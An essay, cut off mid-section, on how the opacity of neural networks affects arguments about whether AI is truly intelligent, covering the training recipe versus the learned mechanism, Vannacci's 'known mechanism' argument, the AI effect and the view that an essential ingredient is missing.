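# How the opacity of deep learning affects judgements about whether AI is intelligent

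## What is known and not known about how a neural network works

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image generators and systems that write software. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a computer changes those numbers step by step until the function gives good answers on examples. The engineers can describe this procedure exactly, but they mostly cannot describe how the finished network gets from a question to an answer.

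That gap has become part of the argument over whether AI is intelligent. Some people argue that builders who do not understand their own machine are unlikely to have given it real intelligence. Others reply that people have always called each other intelligent without knowing how the brain works. The common phrase "nobody understands how AI works" does little to help either side, because it combines several questions, some of which have complete answers.

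### A network of nine numbers

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical model of nerve cells. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the total exceeds the threshold, the unit "fires", meaning that it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they determine what the network does.

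Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. Unit A fires if x + y exceeds 0.5. Unit B fires if x + y exceeds 1.5. An output unit then fires if A − B exceeds 0.5. There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to run them all:

| x | y | x + y | A | B | A − B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
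| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes "exactly one of the two". No single unit can do this, whatever its weights, which is one reason for stacking units in layers. The network has nine parameters, two weights and a threshold for each of its three units. All nine were known before the table was filled in, but the function and the way the network computes it still had to be worked out. A detects "at least one", B detects "both", and B cancels A at the output unit.

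Examining one parameter alone would not have helped much, because its effect depends on the parameters around it. Raising B's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 stops B from ever firing, so the network now computes "at least one". Lowering it to 1.2 instead changes nothing.

### The training recipe

In that example a person picked the parameters, but nobody picks them in deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that the builders choose instead: the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, the objective (a score for how well the network is doing) and the learning rule. Together these make up the training recipe.

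Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs the network on some examples and calculates the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right ones. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (how steeply the loss changes with each parameter) and η for the size of the step. This rule is called gradient descent, and practical versions add refinements. The rule needs units whose output changes smoothly. With the hard thresholds of the nine-number network, moving B from 1.5 to 1.2 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower B. Modern networks therefore use continuous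 functions in place of the threshold.

Afterwards, researchers test the network on examples that were not used in training. If it does badly, they usually change the settings and train it again, according to Stein and Raidl (2026) in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*.

### How much of the recipe is next-word prediction

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network first trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. It is then usually trained further on tasks and feedback. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability.

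The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training sequence for a family of six models. The team first trained the largest to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and a good deal of synthetic text that the team's own software had generated. It then trained the model with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next, the team changed the objective and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model for five kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the learning rule made successful behaviour more likely. The team then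 merged the copies into one model and trained it on demonstrations. Many developers also reward answers that human raters prefer.

The description "it predicts the next word" is true of one part of training, the part that uses the most computing time. It also describes how the finished model produces its answer, one token at a time. But during reinforcement learning there is no given next word to match, and the score depends on whether the model did the task correctly.

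The phrase has a more basic limitation, which would remain even if networks were only pre-trained. It describes what the network is trained to do, but not how the network does it. A network that has to continue "347 × 29 =" could have the answer stored, carry out some form of multiplication, or estimate the size of the answer by one method and work out the last digit by another. The objective favours the right digits whichever method the network uses.

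### The learned mechanism

The learned mechanism is the procedure that the trained parameters carry out. Nobody wrote it, so anyone who wants to know it has to discover it. This was also true of the nine-number network, but the two methods that worked there, running every input and then looking at each unit, do not work on large networks.

Running a network on every possible input is infeasible even for very short inputs. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, which allows about 63 billion different two-token inputs, and pre-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens. Examining every parameter is no more feasible, and would produce only a list of numbers. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put K3, a model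 in its Kimi line, at 2.8 trillion (Kimi, 2026). Reading K3's parameters aloud at one per second would take about 89,000 years.

The difficulty is much older than models of this size. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee by copying his driving. It worked well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had written the training program and had every parameter, but he found the cause only after extensively testing how the software responded to different images, as Davide Castelvecchi recounted in *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016). The network had been steering by the grass at the side of the road, and the bridge had none. Pomerleau knew the training recipe, which was to copy the driver, but not the mechanism it had produced, which was closer to following the grass.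 On ordinary roads the two gave the same result.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly concedes that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability research, which tries to find out what mechanism a model has learned, has since recovered parts of it.

### Why training finds mechanisms that work on new cases

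Why neural networks work on data outside their training examples is a separate puzzle. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still do very well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Older statistical theory led people to expect that a network with enough parameters to memorise its examples would do so, and would then fail on anything new.

Part of the explanation is in hand. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the effect with ordinary polynomials. Take a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, flexible enough to pass through pure noise, and add a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Given points on a straight line, it settles on the straight line, because the higher terms cost something and gain nothing. Given complicated data, it uses the higher terms. What protects against useless memorising is a preference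 for simple solutions, and a small number of parameters is not required. Wilson ties this to a guarantee of a kind that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + Δ √[(K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples, Δ is the range of possible errors and K is the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce the trained network, given its architecture. K is impossible to calculate exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. The parameter count does not appear. A huge network that compresses well and fits its data comes with a good guarantee.

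From this we can tell which networks will do well on new cases, but not why gradient descent should find one of them. Simon and colleagues think most of the remaining work is on that second question. They accept the idea of a built-in preference for simplicity, but point out that theorists have characterised it precisely only in very specific settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that the rigorous results on benign overfitting are for relatively simple models, such as linear regression. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood either, and lists the way networks form their own internal representations of data among the things that do set them apart.

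Simon and colleagues nonetheless argue that a real theory, which they name learning mechanics, is taking shape, though they call present understanding "primitive". Some simplified networks have exact solutions, which show that they learn the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones. Loss falls along regular curves as models, data and computing grow. Engineers can also use theory to choose a step size on a small model and carry it over to a large one. But nobody can yet calculate from first principles how steep those curves will be, and it is still unclear why some learning rules work better than others. To the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory, Simon and colleagues reply that the successful systems are recent and that most sciences took decades too.

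Stein and Raidl are less hopeful. They describe training as a complex system in the natural scientists' sense. The result can depend heavily on the random starting values, each update feeds back into the next, and the whole process is sensitive to the data. Since these features are fundamental to how networks learn, some of the obscurity may be permanent. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Stein and Raidl's worry applies most strongly to a theory that follows each parameter, and Simon and colleagues also regard such a theory as almost hopeless for realistic systems. They want to describe averages instead, much as the gas laws describe pressure without tracking molecules.

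Even with a complete theory of learning, researchers would still have to discover the mechanism a particular model had learned. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and say that theirs will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Such a theory might predict how accurate Pomerleau's network would become without showing that it relied on grass.

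### Opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise

People use "black box" for at least three different situations, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated in "How the machine 'thinks'" (2016). As *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises her scheme, developers may conceal parts of a system, a user may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the system's reasoning may not fit into terms that humans can follow.

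AI companies commonly withhold information about their models. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades companies on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two others no points for basic model information, a category that includes size and architecture. Outsiders don't fully know even how such models were trained. But this secrecy is company policy, and a company could end it quickly.

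A neural network can remain opaque even when its developers keep nothing secret. The K2-Horizon team published the final parameters of all six models, 380 checkpoints saved during training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs and the code. Outsiders can read everything the builders can, but that does not give them a description of what the parameters compute. Stein and Raidl note that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how their network learns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise from opacity caused by the complexity of the computation in scientific software, and singles out the latter because it affects all users equally.

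Opacity, in the sense that matters for judgements about intelligence, is this last condition: every number in the system can be read, and the learned mechanism is still not understood. The definition is weaker than Burrell's third category, which has it that the reasoning *cannot* be put in human terms. Whether that is so is an open empirical question, and it would be a mistake to build the answer into the word. (Usage varies. Simon and colleagues write that the obstacle to a theory is complexity and "not opacity", but by opacity they mean that something is hidden, and in deep learning nothing is.)

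### What people mean by "truly intelligent"

The question of whether a machine is truly intelligent is also ambiguous. Some people who ask it are asking about performance, or whether the machine does what intelligent beings do across a wide enough range of problems. Others are asking about process, or whether it reaches its answers in the right kind of way, for example by reasoning rather than by retrieval or a lucky shortcut. Still others mean conscious understanding, and want to know whether there is any experience behind the answers.

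Performance, process and consciousness are separate questions even in the smallest cases. If someone replaced the nine-number network with a stored list of four answers, no test of its outputs would reveal the swap. Presumably neither version is conscious, but they work differently, because the network combines "at least one" with "both" while the replacement looks up a row.

Opacity affects each meaning of intelligence differently. A person who cares about performance can test a model without knowing its mechanism, although Pomerleau's bridge is a reason to be cautious about tests that resemble the training data. A person who cares about process is asking about the learned mechanism itself, so opacity removes the most direct evidence. Knowing the mechanism might not be enough to settle whether a model has conscious understanding, because people who agreed on every step of the computation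 could still disagree about whether such a computation is ever accompanied by experience.

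## The view that a machine whose workings are known is not intelligent

One way to deny that LLMs are intelligent is to argue that their builders already know how they work, so there is nothing left for intelligence to explain. People often shorten this to "it's just statistics". Vannacci (2026) made the case more carefully in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He was replying to Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who had argued that LLMs already have human-level intelligence, based on their behaviour.

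### An explanation that leaves intelligence out

Vannacci complains that Chen and colleagues treat a person and an LLM as two black boxes and then compare what comes out. In his view only the person is a black box. The letter is brief and leaves some steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. To call something intelligent because of what it does is to offer an explanation of what it does.
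2. If another explanation is sufficient and makes no mention of intelligence, the behaviour gives no reason to suppose that intelligence is there.
3. People design and build LLMs, and they know the operating principle, which is the statistical optimisation of token prediction. The complexity of a model makes it difficult to retrace the steps behind an output, but the principle is no mystery.
4. That principle is sufficient to explain what LLMs do.
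5. So the behaviour of LLMs gives no reason to suppose that they are intelligent.

Vannacci asserts 3 and 4 outright, and he needs something like 1 and 2 to infer 5 from them. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to people because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so there is no rival explanation to prefer. Nobody needs one either, because the concept of intelligence originally comes from the human case.

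He does not claim to have shown that LLMs lack intelligence, and he allows that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible in principle. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's cognitive behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

The principle in step 2 has a good record. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported on Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Hans answered wrongly when he could see nobody who knew the answer. Pfungst found that questioners moved very slightly as the taps reached the right number and that Hans was responding to these movements, which left no reason to suppose that he could add.

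ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966, is an equally clear case. It imitated a psychotherapist, and some users became convinced that it understood them. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA matched the sentence to a pattern, swapped the pronouns and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". Anyone who has read the program's script can explain that reply, and predict the next one, without assuming that ELIZA understands the word "boyfriend".

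### Parrots and enchantment

The best-known argument similar to Vannacci's was published five years earlier. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, based on how likely the words are to combine and without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other subjects, such as energy use and the prejudices in text from the web, but it also offers an explanation of why readers are fooled. People make sense of each other's words by working out what the speaker has in mind, it argues, and they do the same, without noticing, with text that has no mind behind it.

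Bender still holds this view, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. Meanwhile, developers have added reinforcement learning, so training no longer favours only patterns in other people's sentences. The parrot metaphor therefore describes training less well than it did in 2021. It is still worth testing as a claim about the learned mechanism, because "stitching together" is a particular way of producing text that researchers could look for. Vannacci makes a weaker claim, saying what training optimises but leaving open what the model does as a result.

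In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title phrase for a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet so accurate that it can reveal who people really are. They distinguish this from ordinary hype, which covers up failures, because enchantment arises when a system works. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic". After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a reporter for Wired wrote of machines having moments of genius. Campolo and Crawford instead say that AlphaGo had trained on a massive set of earlier games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale beyond any human player.

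Campolo and Crawford argue that describing deep learning as mysterious benefits the people who build it, because nobody can be blamed for what nobody could have understood. They cite a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a deep network to classify people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not say how it did this. They suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can read, and pointed to a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that an accuracy figure had replaced a causal explanation. Pomerleau's network gives a reason to take that objection seriously, since it drove well while steering by the grass.

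The point about responsibility is a good one, but it would hold equally well if the machines were intelligent, since a company could use the mystery of an intelligent system to avoid blame just as easily. Campolo and Crawford go on to say that deep learning is complex statistical modelling and not superhuman intelligence, but who benefits from a description is poor evidence of whether it is true. They also disagree with Vannacci about the facts. They accept that there is little theory to explain why deep learning works so well, which makes it hard to say that knowing the mechanism leaves nothing to explain.

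### The recipe and the mechanism

The main reply to Vannacci is that he explains the behaviour of LLMs by how they were trained, when the question is about the mechanism they learned.

The horse Clever Hans shows the difference between knowing how an animal was trained and knowing how it gets its answers. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him and rewarded correct answers with food, and everyone knew this from the start. The rewards explained why Hans tapped the right number, but not whether he could add, since a horse that watched people's faces would have earned the same food. Pfungst had to run experiments to find out whether Hans was adding or watching faces.

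"Statistical optimisation of token prediction" is the same sort of explanation as the food. It explains why LLMs generally tend to produce the outputs that training favoured, regardless of how a model arrives at them. If a model answers 347 × 29 by multiplying, then multiplying is how it predicts the next token, so both descriptions are correct.

One can check an explanation of this kind by asking what would have changed the answer. Pfungst could say that hiding the questioner would change it, and a reader of ELIZA's script can say which word to leave out. Someone who knows only that training rewarded good predictions cannot say what would have changed any particular output of an LLM. Vannacci concedes that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace, but he treats this as a detail, even though those steps are what anyone asking about process wants to know.

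Vannacci might mean something stricter by the mechanism: all the arithmetic that takes a model from its input to its output. That arithmetic accounts for everything the model does, but the same is true of any program, however capable. No computer could then ever provide the evidence he asks for, which would make his concession that AGI is possible meaningless. If he means the recipe, the evidence is almost too easy to provide, because a description of the recipe does not fully account for even one of a model's answers.

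### Does natural selection explain thinking away?

The same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to people. Biologists know the principle by which natural selection shaped the human brain: variants that left more descendants became more common. Someone could therefore claim that natural selection "fully explains" human thought and that there is no need to suppose anybody thinks. But selection explains why there are animals that reason well, not how they reason. It certainly does not show that they don't reason, since their reasoning helped them leave descendants.

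Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, makes a similar reply using neurons instead of evolution. Billions of neurons fired in complex patterns in Lee Sedol's brain during his match with AlphaGo, but nobody concludes that his play was just neurochemistry and therefore not intelligent.

Vannacci's letter already contains one answer to this: human beings are the standard case of intelligence, so nobody has to infer that they have it, and no explanation of where they came from could take it away. This avoids the absurd conclusion that people aren't intelligent, but it doesn't save the general principle. If people have both intelligence and a history of optimisation, then a history of optimisation can't by itself be a reason for ruling out intelligence.

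A stronger answer would borrow from Bender and colleagues. Developers train an LLM on an enormous record of what intelligent people have written, whereas evolution had no such record to copy. This gives us a special reason to expect an LLM to seem intelligent whether or not it is. The same is true of a parrot that says "good morning", but not of a crow that bends a piece of wire into a hook. I think this is the best form of the position, though it is no longer quite Vannacci's, because it claims that the mechanism is copying rather than that the mechanism is known. Evidence can count against that claim. A model that gives a correct answer nobody had written before cannot have copied that answer whole, though it may still have recombined familiar steps. But Alan Turing (1950), the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, asked who could be certain that his own original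 work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Anyone who argues that a model is not intelligent because it recombines familiar steps therefore has to say which kinds of recombination fall short of intelligence.

### The AI effect

Critics of the view also explain its appeal by the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, or once they know how the machine does it. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish these two triggers, but the difference matters for opaque machines, which can succeed at a task without anyone knowing how they do it.

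Turing was interested in how explaining a machine affects whether people think it intelligent. In a 1948 report, quoted in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020), he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether an observer regards something as intelligent depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not. Two years later Turing noted that describing the kind of method by which a machine could do something supposedly impossible makes little impression. Listeners feel that the method, since it must be mechanical, "is really rather base".

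He thought this applied to brains too. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a BBC radio debate (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing remarked that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". If he was right, a complete account of Lee Sedol's brain would make his play look like donkey-work, even though he would play just as well. The advantage that Vannacci gives to human beings would then be partly due to how little neuroscience can explain so far.

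Proudfoot goes further and reads Turing as holding that intelligence is like colour, in that the responses of suitable observers are part of the concept. On this view, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game, where the interrogator has to tell the computer from a human being. Experts on machines do not count as average. This would reverse Vannacci's argument, because learning how a machine worked would reveal nothing about its intelligence and would disqualify the learner from judging it. A serious drawback is that intelligence would then depend partly on the judge not knowing too much, and few people who argue about whether LLMs reason think that this is what they are arguing about.

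Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 1961 that "intelligence" means little more than the performances people respect but do not understand. He compared it to "depth" in mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once someone understands the proof. Programmers, he wrote, never find a "heart" in a program, because the high-level routines only pass control to other routines, and the low-level ones, which do the work, are senseless loops. Minsky warned against concluding from this that programs cannot think, since human beings might look the same if anyone understood them equally well.

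Weizenbaum described the same loss of wonder in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. He wrote that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains its workings in plain language. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curio rather than as something intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped that readers would reconsider ELIZA in this way, and they had good reason to, because it was a set of patterns and templates. So it is not always a mistake to think less of a machine after learning how it works.

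The historian Pamela McCorduck described the other trigger, success, in *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter named this pattern Tesler's Theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom he credited with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said that he had actually described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Both versions apply even if nobody knows how the machine works.

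Krašovec treats the effect as a prejudice. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they cannot easily imagine one without the other. They could enjoy ELIZA as they would a puppet show, playing along while knowing that nobody was there. Playing along is harder with a really capable machine, because if it is intelligent then it ought to be self-aware, yet people feel sure that it is not. They resolve the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent. He compares this to past denials that animals, women and non-white people were intelligent.

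Krašovec's main evidence is Go. Before 2016, commentators said computers could not play it well because it called for something like artistic intuition. By 2023, the writer James Bridle was grouping Go with chess as a narrow domain of puzzles and contrasting both with imagination and creativity. This is suggestive, but Krašovec does not show that Bridle, or any other critic he discusses, had ever thought that Go needed imagination. The earlier and later claims may have come from different people, none of whom changed their mind.

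Krašovec defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous and effective decisions based on sensing an environment. Deep learning meets this definition, but he says early AI does not, because it applied preset rules. If so, there is also an awkward consequence, which is that McCorduck's critics were right about many of the programs of their day, and for the reason they gave. Like them, Krašovec sometimes treats knowledge of how a program works as grounds for denying that it is intelligent.

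### What Deep Blue taught people about chess

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people stopped treating chess as a test of machine intelligence. Those who see the AI effect as a bias would consider this a textbook example. Another explanation is that people had learned that playing chess well doesn't require intelligence.

People had grounds for thinking that winning at chess was a sign of general intelligence, since humans who play chess superbly can also do a great deal else. Hofstadter had speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He was wrong. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, scored them by criteria that engineers and grandmasters had worked out, and could do nothing but play chess. It would have been unreasonable to keep treating a win at chess as a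 sign of general intelligence in a machine.

The reasoning fits the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after a win = odds before × P(win | generally intelligent) / P(win | not generally intelligent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally intelligent machine would have a 0.5 chance of beating the chess champion and that people gave any other machine a 0.001 chance. A win would then multiply the odds that a machine is generally intelligent by 500. Deep Blue showed that 0.001 was far too low. If the correct figure is also 0.5, a win leaves the odds unchanged. This correction doesn't affect human players, because no human searches 200 million positions a second.

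When a machine succeeds at a task, a person can no longer consistently believe both that the task needs intelligence and that machines have none. They can give up either belief. Someone who always gives up the belief about the task, whatever is inside the machine, is showing a bias and is not learning from the machines.

Deep Blue's design was a reason to stop believing that chess needs intuition. AlphaGo's victory was less decisive about Go. Its search relied on networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves, and nobody could tell from those networks what made a move look promising. The victory was equally compatible with Go needing no intuition and with a machine having something like intuition.

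Some scepticism about the intelligence of Go programs was still justified. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, whom Krašovec criticises, pointed out that the rules of Go are fixed and that the game takes place in a closed environment. Even a very strong Go program therefore gives little evidence of ability at other tasks. But this objection depends on the program's narrowness, so it is hard to apply to an LLM that translates, writes software and does mathematics.

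### Why opacity gives little protection

If explaining a machine makes it seem less intelligent, a machine that nobody can explain should keep seeming intelligent. To some extent this happens. Campolo and Crawford describe people who admired a system more because they could not follow what it was doing. Lee Sedol said he was speechless after the game in which AlphaGo played its 37th move, which experts had thought very strange. Yet LLMs are among the most opaque programs ever made, and people still often deny that they are intelligent.

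Some people deny that deep learning systems are intelligent even though the systems are opaque. This is partly because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Success alone can trigger the effect, even when nobody understands how the machine works. But that doesn't explain why these people call the systems "just statistics" or "just autocomplete", as if someone had explained how they work.

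People seem to accept a one-line description of the method as an explanation. In a 2021 book that Krašovec quotes, Crawford describes how game-playing programs play and analyse millions of games, and comments, "This is not magic; it is statistical analysis at scale". That is true, but it is equally true of every move AlphaGo made, including those in the fourth game, which it lost. So it cannot explain why the 37th move was good, or why AlphaGo chose it.

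Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, went further on the blog of Communications of the ACM. She responded to the claim that nobody understands large AI models by writing that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that a network is a white box. She was criticising the demand for understanding, and drew no conclusion about intelligence. She argued that a network that recognises dogs need not use the features that people would list, such as a wet nose, and that people may not use them either, but may go by the gait or the tilt of the head. She concluded that the search for meaningful units is misguided.

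This is a fair warning against expecting human concepts everywhere, but it is no reason to think there is nothing to find. Pomerleau had to discover that his network was using the concept of grass, even though the concept is a familiar one.

Turing argued in 1950 that people believe machines can never surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. Minsky made the same point in 1961, observing that a mathematician who proposes a set of axioms does not thereby know every theorem that follows. Similarly, someone who has an LLM's recipe and parameters does not thereby know all their consequences.

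Weizenbaum's observer, who thinks "I could have written that", was right about ELIZA. A competent programmer today could also write a small program to train a language model, but could not write the parameters it produces. Understanding the program can easily make people feel that they understand the parameters too. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found similar overconfidence about everyday objects in 2002. People rated their understanding of things like zips and flush toilets quite highly, then lowered the rating after trying to write out how the objects worked. Experiments on explanation could test whether a short account of training makes people think less of an LLM.

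The other reason opacity gives a machine little protection from being judged unintelligent is that people hold illegibility itself against it. Turing anticipated this in 1948, when he wrote that people have little temptation to imagine intelligence if they can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, "or if there seems to be little underlying plan". Someone who looks at a trillion numbers sees no plan in them. So an opaque machine may escape being explained but then look haphazard, the word Bender and colleagues used.

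Some complaints about illegibility are sound. If a court refuses someone bail on a program's advice, that person deserves a reason, however intelligent the program is. Another sound complaint is about evidence. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, whom Campolo and Crawford quote, altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint to see, and an image classifier confidently labelled it a gibbon. They reasonably inferred from the network's behaviour that a model can label its test images correctly without truly understanding the task.

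A much worse inference is that a process nobody can read cannot be reasoning. Krašovec points out that other people are black boxes too, and that people only think they have access to the workings of their own intelligence. Few listeners think less of Beethoven because he could not have explained how he composed. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky does not blame the most creative people for being unable to explain how they do it, but he objects to the idea that nobody ever could.

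Vannacci relies on the machine being explained, while Campolo and Crawford complain that it isn't, so neither position fits the charge sometimes made against sceptics in general, that they count both an explanation and the lack of one against a machine. Anyone who did both could learn nothing about the machine's intelligence from interpretability research. A sceptic who cares about process can avoid this by saying, before researchers report their findings, which learned mechanisms would count as reasoning and which as parroting. Vannacci's criterion does not allow for this, because any mechanism researchers found, even one that worked through a problem just as a careful person would, would become part of the known explanation and so another reason to leave intelligence out of it.

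## The view that something essential is missing

Many people who doubt that LLMs are truly intelligent do not claim to know how the models work. They believe the models lack some property that is essential to true intelligence. Some of them name the property, and others say only that it must exist. Unlike Vannacci, most of them are making a claim about what the learned mechanism contains, so discoveries about that mechanism could support or weaken their view.

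Rodney Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay for Nature, gave an analogy that shows why the idea is reasonable. Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, imagined programmers who don't quite understand physics and who simulate falling and colliding objects without including mass. The falling would look right, because gravity accelerates everything equally. The collisions would not. If an object of mass m₁ moving at speed v hits a stationary object of mass m₂ head-on, and no energy is lost, the speeds afterwards are

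v₁ = v (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) and v₂ = 2v m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

A 7-kilogram bowling ball that hits a 60-gram tennis ball in this way keeps about 98% of its speed, and the tennis ball moves off at almost twice the bowling ball's original speed. A simulation without mass has to treat the two balls alike, so the bowling ball stops. Neither a faster computer nor tuning would correct this error, because the simulation has no variable for mass.

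LLMs might be in the same position. Their success at a huge range of tasks is not evidence that they have the essential ingredient, just as getting the falling right was not evidence that the simulation included mass. They also make mistakes that a person with the same knowledge would not make, and one missing ingredient might explain these better than a long list of unrelated faults. Because the models are opaque, their developers cannot answer this argument by pointing to the ingredient.

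How convincing this view is depends on the reasons for thinking something is missing. Its supporters give four: a repeated pattern of failure, a comparison with how humans learn, a theory of what thought requires, and their inability to see where in the machine the intelligence could be. Many people combine these reasons, but a complete understanding of an LLM would affect them very differently.

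### Repeated failures

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a typical failure of AI models. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When asked to fix the second bug, it brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the same models' scores on difficult tests. He suggested that companies design training tasks with those tests in mind, and that the models then generalise poorly to other work.

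Since the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has used the failures of neural networks to argue that they lack something essential. In a 1998 paper, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 as 1010 expect 1111 to come out as 1111. The network gave 1110. Its last input had always been 0 in training, so the weights on that input never affected the loss and gradient descent did not change them. Marcus concluded that such networks have no way to represent the rule "whatever the input is, output the same", which holds for any value of a variable.

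In June 2025 Marcus made a similar diagnosis of far larger models. Researchers at Apple had reported that models trained to reason could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but only when the stack was small. The method is the same for any number of discs, but n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight discs therefore take 255 correct moves, and Marcus granted that many people would fail at that too.

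AI systems' failures can support the view that something essential is missing without showing what it is. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay drafted shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, states, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". Its candidates include memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but it acknowledges that all are debatable, since ChatGPT, for example, already has a form of memory.

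Understanding a model completely would not correct its failures, but researchers could then find out whether those failures have a common cause. That cause could be a missing ingredient, as when a physics simulation leaves out mass and so gets every collision wrong. If the model's mistakes came instead from hundreds of separate gaps in its training, there would be no single ingredient to look for.

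### Driving lessons

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied within hours.

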